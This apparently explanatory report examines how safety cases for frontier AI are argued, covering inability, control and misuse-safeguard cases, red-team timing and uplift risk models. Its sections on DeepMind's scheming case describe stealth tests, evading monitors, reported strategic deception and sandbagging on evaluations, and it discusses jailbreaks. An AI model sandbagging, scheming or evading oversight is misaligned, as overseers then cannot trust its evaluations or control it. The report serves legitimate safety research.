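# Feasibility evidence and direct risk evaluation in safety cases for frontier AI

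## What a safety case is and the two questions its evidence can answer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI systems, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable anyone can build. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a safety case is usually used. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator.

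Unlike a collection of test results, a safety case includes an argument that the system is safe. The developer must explain how evidence such as benchmark scores and precautions supports that conclusion, rather than leave readers to work it out. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

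The objective defines what "safe enough" means. For example, it might require that the system have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. An early case might have only a qualitative objective, such as "no unacceptable risk", but either kind of objective has to concern an outcome. "We ran the best available tests" is not a suitable objective because it describes a procedure, and a developer could run excellent tests on a dangerous system.

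The scope of a safety case is the range of conditions under which its argument holds. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, which lets people send queries without holding a copy of the model. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer allows for a year of gains from better prompting and better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), plus some further training. If the model improves by more than this, the developer has to write a new case. Publishing the model for anyone to download would also take it outside the scope.

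Arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence is the set of observable facts underneath those claims. The sketch uses an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm in question. Simplified, the top claim is that this model, offered through this interface, poses no unacceptable risk of mass-casualty harm. Four sub-claims carry it:

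1. The developer's list of dangerous abilities, or "red lines", covers every plausible route from the model to harm on that scale.
2. A model that stays below every red line cannot cause such harm, even if it or its users try.
3. This model stays below every red line today.
4. Improvements after release will not push it over a red line before the case expires.

Each sub-claim needs a different kind of evidence. A report on how the developer searched for risks supports the claim that the list of risks is complete, and consultation with experts supports the choice of red lines. Evaluation results and reports from outside red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, show where the model stands today. The only evidence about the months after release is a forecast from past trends.

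A reviewer then has to check separately whether the sub-claims imply the top claim and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. If the developer left out the sub-claim about later improvements, every test result would still be sound, but the argument would fail because it would show only that the model is safe on release day. Buhl and colleagues say that their sketch only illustrates the form, and that a case built this way might not be good enough even for near-term systems.

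### From reactors to language models

In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft. The accident killed 204 miners, and within two years the law required every seam to have at least two ways out. Cullen's *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996) contrasts that rule with the safety case. A fixed rule works when everyone understands the hazard. Major accidents in complicated plants tend to come from several faults coinciding, and the same combination seldom recurs, so the law came to require operators to find their own hazards and show in a safety case that they had them under control.

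Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, a plant needs a licence before it operates, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a toxic release followed at Seveso in Italy two years later. British regulations of 1984 then required safety reports from manufacturers handling certain dangerous substances. The Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Cullen led the inquiry, and from 1992 offshore work could not lawfully go ahead until the regulator had accepted the operator's safety case. Operators could be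 prosecuted for departing from the procedures in their own safety cases. Railways came under similar rules in 1994.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. It reasoned that capability tests were enough to rule out the gravest harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause them. More capable models might need other kinds of argument, and AISI wanted to sketch those before anyone depended on them. Safety cases also suited a fast-moving technology that developers were approaching in different ways, because each developer could argue from its own system and safeguards. Anthropic had already tentatively planned "affirmative cases" for models at the fourth of its safety levels, and Google DeepMind had listed a safety case checked by a red team among its deployment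 measures.

AISI's researchers have written safety case sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. But Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They also list the wording of the top-level claim as an open problem. The wording matters because "this system can be run safely" and "this system will not do serious harm" need different evidence.

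### What is possible and what will happen

Engineers can park loaded lorries on a new bridge, measure how far the deck sags, and conclude that it can carry 40 tonnes. The chance that the bridge fails in service over the next fifty years also depends on how many overweight lorries ignore the weight limit, how fast road salt corrodes the steel, whether floods scour the foundations, and whether inspectors turn up, none of which the load test measures.

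Evidence about AI systems divides in the same way. Feasibility evidence bears on whether any combination of safeguards, users and access limits would let the system run without unacceptable harm. Direct risk evaluation estimates how much harm to expect from the system over a stated period, given the users it will actually have. This report uses the two labels to sort the literature, though they are not established terms there.

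A feasibility claim is a claim that something is possible. One acceptable arrangement is enough to prove it, even if nobody ever adopts that arrangement. A risk claim is about what will happen, so it covers everything that affects the outcome, including things that have little to do with the model, such as a customer's carelessness or a budget cut in the monitoring team. If the system as people use it carries an acceptable risk, then an acceptable arrangement exists, because people are already using one. The reverse inference fails because an acceptable arrangement can exist without anyone ever using it.

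Let *t* be the highest acceptable probability of some harm over a given period, P(*a*) the probability that the system will run under arrangement *a*, and P(harm | *a*) the probability of that harm if it does. The feasibility claim is that P(harm | *a*) ≤ *t* for at least one *a*. The risk claim is that the sum of P(*a*) × P(harm | *a*) over all arrangements is at most *t*.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the limit on the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 100,000. A model kept off the internet and under constant monitoring has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, and the same model without those safeguards has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The feasibility claim is true, since the risk with safeguards is a tenth of the limit. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the safeguards are not in force that year, because someone switched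 off the monitor or a customer found a way to connect the model to the web. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, ten times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possible lapse. Finding out how often safeguards lapse would therefore change this estimate far more than further testing of the monitored model.

Nuclear regulators ask for both kinds of assurance in one document. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for a clear argument that a facility can be operated safely and a demonstration that the operator has reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must therefore keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Inspectors also look for assurance that the operator has identified every limit and condition the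 case relies on and can trace each one through to its implementation in the plant. Some risk remains even then. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, who had investigated the loss of a military aircraft whose safety case wrongly declared it safe, wanted the argument in a safety case to be that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe.

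Buhl and colleagues instead borrow a distinction from European railway regulation between arguments from direct risk estimates, from comparison with other systems, and from guidelines. An argument from comparison is still about what will happen, but in relative terms. For example, the maker of a self-driving car might argue that the car will be at least as safe on the road as a human driver. A developer who argues from guidelines shows that it has followed accepted practice, which is evidence about actual risk only if someone has established that the practice keeps risk down. Industries with long records can rely on such arguments, but Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI does not yet have the settled standards these arguments need.

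### Four kinds of argument

The most widely used classification comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which describes four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause one because of measures such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these arguments in roughly this order as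 systems become more powerful.

Buhl and colleagues classify all four under direct risk estimates. This is reasonable if the arguments are grouped by their conclusions, but the evidence behind them answers different questions.

Control arguments are mostly about feasibility. The developer specifies a set of safety measures and tries to show that neither users nor the AI can get around them. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model are pursuing their best strategy for causing harm, and a red team tries to carry out such strategies. This test does not measure how often anyone would really try. The conclusion may therefore overstate the risk, since real attackers may be rarer or less able than assumed. It may also understate the risk, because it holds only while the measures are in place and working as they did in the test.

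Inability arguments also answer the feasibility question, but for every realistic arrangement, including one with no safeguards. If such an argument succeeds, it also settles the risk question, because a system that cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting will not cause it in the actual deployment. Evaluators then don't need to estimate how many attackers there will be or whether the monitor will stay on. This is a large part of the appeal of inability arguments, and Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to rely on them. But because the argument must hold in "any realistic setting", evaluators have to match the ingenuity of everyone who will later use the model, and Clymer and colleagues admit that this could be hard to justify.

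For trustworthiness, the question is one of risk, because the developer is predicting what a capable system will do. Tests show how the system behaved on inputs the evaluators chose, but in use it will receive others. Clymer and colleagues highlight two ways this can go wrong. The first is distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from those in testing. For example, users may together put far more effort than the evaluators did into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The second is a black swan, an input so rare that testers never encounter it. If one query in ten million triggers a disastrous response, a test of 100,000 queries has about a 99% chance of missing it, while a service that handles 100 million queries a day would produce about ten such responses daily.

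Deference arguments can in principle address whichever question people ask the advisers. In the version that Clymer and colleagues describe, the advisers judge whether other AI systems pose a catastrophic risk, so their judgment is indirect evidence on the risk question. The developer also has to show first that the advisers are trustworthy.

Whatever mixture a developer uses, Clymer and colleagues want the safety case to conclude that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below an acceptable level (their example is 0.1%). Evidence of inability or control is not enough to establish this on its own. Their method therefore has a separate step in which the developer justifies its assumptions about the deployment, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure from thieves, or that companies with permission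 to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service. These assumptions are about how people and organisations will behave, so further testing of the model does not make them more likely to be true.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A similar gap appears in the limits that developers set for themselves. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which together make up risk in the definition that Feakins and colleagues take from international safety standards.

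The safety frameworks that AI companies had published by 2024 were built mainly around capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues treat these thresholds as proxies, which measure something indirectly related to risk rather than risk itself. They are practical because evaluators can test whether a model passes a set of tasks, but can't watch a system for ten million years to measure how often it causes a disaster. Buhl and colleagues think that objectives should move towards direct measures of risk as the methods improve.

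A model can exceed a capability threshold while staying within a risk threshold, or the reverse. A model with alarming abilities may be well within a risk threshold if only a few vetted researchers can use it, on isolated machines. A model that shows no dangerous capabilities in testing may still exceed a risk threshold if a hospital relies on it and it fails there. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that capability is far from the only source of risk, and mention both malfunction in high-stakes settings and the diffuse effects of very wide use. Risk can also change while the model and its test scores stay the same, such as when a company expands a service from a thousand users to a hundred million.

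There is also no agreement on where a risk threshold for frontier AI should lie. Some other industries use bands. Risk above a certain level is unacceptable, risk below a lower level needs no further action, and in between the operator must do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce it. Clymer and colleagues point to civil aviation, which grades likelihood and severity on five-step scales and requires more severe outcomes to be less likely. The published figures for AI are only illustrations. One is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a one-year deployment, which is 10,000 times the annual limit of one in ten million in a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, though both concern disasters with deaths in the thousands.

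A developer who uses capability thresholds still needs to explain why staying below them keeps the risk acceptable. In the sketched inability argument, the explanation is the claim that a model below every red line cannot cause mass-casualty harm. Expert judgement about how such harm comes about supports this claim, and a model's test scores, however low, cannot replace that judgement.

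## Showing that a system lacks a dangerous capability

In December 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which provides a template for a cyber inability argument. Goemans and colleagues thought developers were already arguing from inability whenever they cited test results as a reason to release a model, but left most of the argument's steps unstated. The template spells out those steps for an imaginary system, as a proof of concept.

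### From cyber risk to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues kept this claim qualitative because they didn't think anyone could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk limit. They split attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques defenders already see, and novel ones, which nobody has seen.

Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on them to watch for new methods after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Even an inability argument therefore depends partly on how a company will behave. Goemans and colleagues warn that an attack might do its damage before anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

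For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the computer systems of critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The developer has to show that the AI can't give the analyst the abilities of the next tier, someone with one to three years' professional cybersecurity experience.

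The developer must test at least the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but the reasoning holds only if the developer has found the easiest routes, and the developer may miss some because governments keep some attack methods secret. It also holds only if tasks that are hard for people are hard for the model too.

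Evaluators can't test a model by having it attack a real power station, so the next step is to choose proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Software can grade these instantly by checking whether the model found the string. One set of exercises tests finding weaknesses, and another tests exploiting them.

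The developer has to defend both the tasks and the pass mark. The tasks must resemble the real activity closely enough that a model failing them couldn't help with an actual attack. The pass mark must correspond to a real difference in skill, so evaluators need to know how a data analyst and a junior security worker would each score using only a search engine. Experiments with people are the best way to find out, but volunteers may not have a criminal's motives or constraints. Evaluators may also feel commercial pressure to pick tasks that the model does badly on, which is why Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection.

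Evaluators also have to choose a test setting. They can let the model work alone as an agent, have a person help it with hints and adjustments, or run a human uplift study, a randomised trial that compares people who have the AI with people who don't. A developer may need more than one of these. For example, an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model that does better than the same attacker using chat, and a trial limited to chat would miss this.

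The argument ultimately rests on the test results. A score below the pass mark supports the safety case only if the evaluators made no serious mistakes in running or interpreting the test and were good enough at elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. Independent reviewers can check for mistakes in the testing. The elicitation has to match what the attacker in the risk model could manage. That standard is low if the attacker is a data analyst with $1,000 and very high if it is a state that can retrain the model on its own secret data.

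Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and say that a later version might attach probabilities. Adding probabilities would make a large difference. If a case needs six independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%.

In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it thought an inability argument was good enough for systems with sufficiently low capabilities. Confidence should fall as test results approach the thresholds, it said, because doubts about the tests, the thresholds and the model's honesty then matter more. AISI's later work on safety cases has mostly concerned other kinds of argument. In 2025 it published a sketch based on control in January, one based on debate in May, and an example based on safeguards against misuse in June.

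### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

A model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Unlike the cyber template, their argument was about a real model that Google was using internally.

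*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument with two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about the setting it runs in) and stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) to cause severe harm. In the second, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If such harm requires both, proving that the model lacks either one is enough to rule it out.

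DeepMind's researchers were mainly concerned about a model sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. They thought such a model would need only basic situational awareness to be dangerous, but would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. They reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill. The safety case is therefore partly a control argument, since a model under weaker supervision could do harm with less stealth.

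The researchers wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to do something illicit and remove the traces. In another, it has to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system doesn't flag it. In a third, it plays a customer support agent who can work faster by breaking the rules but loses points if an occasional check catches it. A model counts as lacking top human-level stealth only if it does worse than human participants.

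The awareness tests have less variety. In nine of the eleven, the model must detect that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. For example, a setting might limit the length of its answers when the task requires a long one. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests that demanded the most concealment. Google DeepMind later ran the tests on an early version of the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, giving it 50 attempts. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that it solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges, and describes its performance as broadly similar to that of the 2.5 models.

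DeepMind also used these scores to judge other findings. Outside testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

The argument holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness, but having two conditions adds less assurance if DeepMind could be wrong about both for the same reason. Suppose that DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements could be wrong only for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if half of the doubt about each comes from the same possibility, that the model is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its real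 ability), the chance is at least 5%. Sandbagging is a particular worry here because a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and some stealth to hide what it can do, so a model with more of these abilities may be better at failing the tests on purpose.

DeepMind's researchers themselves listed many defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. Several concern the comparison with human employees. An AI might work too fast for its supervisors, have many more opportunities to do harm, or write code too sophisticated for them to understand. People might also supervise it less closely than they would a colleague, because it produces so much code or because close supervision is expensive. In any of these cases, the AI could succeed even if it were less stealthy than the most capable humans.

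Other defeaters concern the tests. Few people took part in the human comparison, and their results were noisy. The model could be capable of more than it showed if it sandbagged or was poorly elicited, and better scaffolding could let it do more in future. The tests might also be too specific or too hard. A test that is too hard weakens an inability argument, because a model could fail it and still be able to do damage in an easier real situation. It is also unclear whether a model that fails these tests would fail to sabotage code or research, since the test scenarios are quite different.

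The researchers still thought their case would hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the case from outside, judged that the test results only weakly supported the claim about actual deployment.

### How much one failed test proves

If a model breaks into a practice system, it can break into that system. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and have failed for some other reason. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a failure should change an evaluator's mind:

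odds of inability after the test = odds before × P(fail | model lacks the ability) ÷ P(fail | model has the ability)

Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails the test 95% of the time and passes the rest by luck. A model that has the ability fails 50% of the time when evaluators elicit it poorly. If an evaluator starts with even odds that the model lacks the ability and then sees one failure, the odds of inability rise from 1 to 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9. That is a probability of about 66%, which leaves about one chance in three that the model has the ability.

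The starting odds also matter. As models improve, evaluators have more reason to expect the next one to have the ability. If an evaluator starts out thinking there is only a 20% chance that the model lacks it, the same failure raises this to about 32%, so the model is still more likely than not to have the ability. This is one reason AISI's confidence in inability arguments should fall as models get closer to a threshold, even if they keep failing the test.

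A capable model might fail half the time for ordinary reasons, such as a poor prompt, a missing tool like a web browser, or evaluators who gave up too early. Goemans and colleagues call this "prosaic underelicitation" and point out that prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can dramatically improve a model's performance.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on evaluations, and that it mattered less in a safety case limited to human misuse. It matters a great deal in a safety case about scheming, because the model might have its own reasons to look harmless.

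Narrow proxy tasks cause a different problem. A test may accurately show that a model fails the proxy task, yet the model can still do the dangerous task it stands for. For example, a model might never try to edit its configuration file but still get all the information it needs about its surroundings from documents that users give it.

An inability case needs a forecast as well as test results because tools developed after testing could make the model more capable. Even if the evaluators made no mistakes, a model that can't do something in May might manage it in October with the same weights and a better agent built around it.

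### Better elicitation, more tests and safety margins

Developers have some good replies to this. With better elicitation, a capable model will fail less often, so a failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability. If a capable model would fail only 10% of the time instead of 50%, one failure raises the probability that the model lacks the capability from even odds to about 90%. In the most thorough version that Goemans and colleagues describe, evaluators keep revising their prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. They also follow public leaderboards to see how well similar models perform for other people.

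Fine-tuning a model on examples of successful work should also make it hard for the model to keep holding back. But this can fail if the examples are poor or the model doesn't apply what it learned to new tasks. Some attackers may also have better training data than the evaluators, and they have no reason to share their improvements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into its assessments.

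These doubts limit how much a failed test can prove. Suppose that 5% of models with a dangerous ability would hide it no matter what the evaluators did. A model with the ability would then fail the test at least 5% of the time. If evaluators initially think the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, one failure can justify at most about 95% confidence that it lacks it. Better prompts and tools can't raise this limit.

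Repeating the test helps less when the failures share a cause. With the original figures of 95% and 50%, five independent failures would raise the probability that the model lacks the capability from even odds to about 96%. But if a capable model failed the first time because the evaluators left out a tool, it will probably fail the next four times for the same reason. In the extreme case, where every repeat must give the same result as the first, the probability stays at 66% however many times they run the test.

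A set of different tests has the same problem if the tests are too alike. If a model failed all eleven of DeepMind's awareness tests and the failures were independent, these figures would put the probability that it lacks the capability at 99.9%. If the nine configuration-file tests amount to only one independent test, the model has effectively failed three tests, and the probability is about 87%, roughly what three quite different tests would give.

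Repeated attempts help catch a model that succeeds only occasionally. In its cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model fails all of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all of 200, the rate could be as high as about 1.5%. That is much more reassuring, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts could still expect to succeed at that rate.

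A safety margin makes the test easier than the dangerous activity. Suppose that a harmless model fails the easier test 60% of the time and a dangerous one only 5% of the time. If the model was equally likely to be harmless or dangerous before the test, a failure raises the probability that it is harmless to about 92%. This is stronger evidence than failing the original test would give, but 40% of harmless models will pass the easier test and trigger a false alarm. DeepMind's "alert thresholds" serve this purpose. They are meant to warn the company that a model may reach one of its main capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, before the next full assessment.

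DeepMind's cyber results show how quickly new models can use up such a margin. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hardest challenges in the original set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. In November 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. The model found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but DeepMind's experts thought it could probably have solved those properly as well. DeepMind had prepared 13 harder and more realistic challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. In preliminary results Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

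The alarm worked as intended, but the inability claim then rested on weaker evidence, because once a model passes the easy test, the developer has to rely on a harder one that even a dangerous model is more likely to fail. Scoring only complete attacks weakens the evidence further. A model that completes all but one stage scores zero, just like a model that completes none, yet a moderately skilled attacker might be able to supply the missing stage. Tests in which a person gives the model some help, as in the cyber template, would measure how much help it needs.

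A developer can also move the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. DeepMind then revised its framework. Gemini 3 Pro is below the new alert threshold, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark. DeepMind says the new threshold better reflects real-world harm, and that may well be right. But a margin protects people only if the developer needs a good reason to change it, preferably one written down before it sees the scores.

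### Which inability claims still stand

Capability tests are no longer as decisive as they were for AISI in 2024. By the autumn of 2026, whether a developer could argue that a model was incapable of causing a harm depended on the model and the harm. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the most serious level for cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that the model falls below that threshold, and has to rely on safeguards and limits on access.

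For some other harms, developers still argue that a model is safe because it lacks the necessary capability. In the system card (the accompanying report on testing) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released the same month, Anthropic claims that the model has not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Staying below this threshold doesn't show that a model is unable to help with known weapons.

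Google DeepMind's general policy also still relies partly on inability. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, the company considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Only a model that reaches a critical level needs a formal safety case. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to write out, for most models, the inability argument that Goemans and colleagues wanted from developers.

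The same version gives stealth and situational awareness a more definite role. In 2025 DeepMind called its assessment of them exploratory and attached no explicit rule for accepting the risk. These capabilities now define a "tracked" level, one step below the critical levels. When a model reaches it, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider how the model tends to behave and how good the company's defences are. A high score on these tests would thus lead to further assessment, but would not necessarily stop the model's use.

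The AI Security Institute expects arguments for more capable systems to still include some inability claims, even when developers rely on safeguards. For example, a company might use a monitor to stop criminals from misusing its model, but it would still need to show that the model couldn't evade the monitor by itself.

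## Showing that a capable system can be operated safely

When a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a developer can rely on an inability case while the model lacks dangerous capabilities, but after that needs explicit mitigations and a safety case built on them. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model at the "High" capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026, the safeguards have to do this during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

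Developers learn how good their safeguards are mainly by having people or AI systems try to defeat them. The attacker in a control argument is the model itself, but a detailed example from 2025 deals with human attackers.

### Timing the red team

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI helped to write, describes a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant through an API. Capability tests have shown that without safeguards the assistant would give people meaningful help in causing some large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the assistant is unable to help. The developer has to show that the assistant with its safeguards adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year.

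The attackers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers screen the requests and the answers. Users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts, and identity checks make it hard to open new ones. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains the assistant and the classifiers every day on the jailbreaks it finds.

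Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to as many requests as they can. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

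A curve showing how long jailbreaks take is more useful here than a pass or fail result. Government tests had found existing models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, so models would usually fail a test of whether anyone can get through. The time required matters because a novice who needs weeks of extra work for each answer may give up.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the test conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. The red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order. They have at least a novice's resources, including a cash budget and access to black markets. The developer hires them for their skill and pays them more when they succeed. They own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a flaw that would delay a release.

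Account bans and daily retraining need special treatment in the test. Repeated bans would leave red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. With daily retraining, a red-teamer who has a working jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon, before the next update, but experts think a real novice would have no use for more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three successes or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

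The test also assumes that the assistant will behave the same way with real users. Clymer and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that the language models of 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That is itself an inability claim, and a developer would have to check it again for every new model.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

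The red team's curves don't show how many people will be harmed. To estimate that, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. It rests on one formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts people make each year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* describes how long people persist, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, which is the harm the assistant adds.

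Safeguards enter the formula only through *p(t)*. Suppose that a novice needs answers to *r* requests and could get *Q* answers a day from an assistant without safeguards. That takes *r/Q* days. With safeguards, the novice must spend a further *E(r)* days evading them, which is the quantity the red team measured. The model assumes that the novice then has the same chance of success as before, only later:

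p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Safeguards triple the time everything takes, so nine months of work with the safeguarded assistant achieves as much as three months without safeguards. As in the example case, nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of effective work.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with assistant, no safeguards | Success with assistant and safeguards |
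|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.075% | 1.35% | 0.225% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths a year is 7.5 with no assistant, 135 with an unprotected assistant and 22.5 with a protected one. The protected assistant therefore adds 15 expected deaths a year, compared with 127.5 for the unprotected one.

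This calculation turns a finding about safeguards into a claim about risk. The red team found only that safeguards triple the time. The other inputs came from expert surveys and capability tests. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the protected assistant adds 150 expected deaths. If there are ten attempts, but a fifth of the attackers persist for nine months and 55% give up after one month, it adds 30. The red team's result is the same in all these cases, so more red-teaming would not show which of them is right.

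Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Another is that novices will make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, although an attacker might well switch to requests that the safeguards let through. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that a developer who makes every estimate pessimistic will keep raising false alarms. I expect most disputes about a real case of this kind to concern *a*, *D* and *f(t)*, for which there is little data.

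### When the safeguards weaken

After release, far more people look for jailbreaks than any developer could hire, and one of them may publish a method that everyone else can copy. An attacker who copies it needs almost none of the time that the red team's curve predicts.

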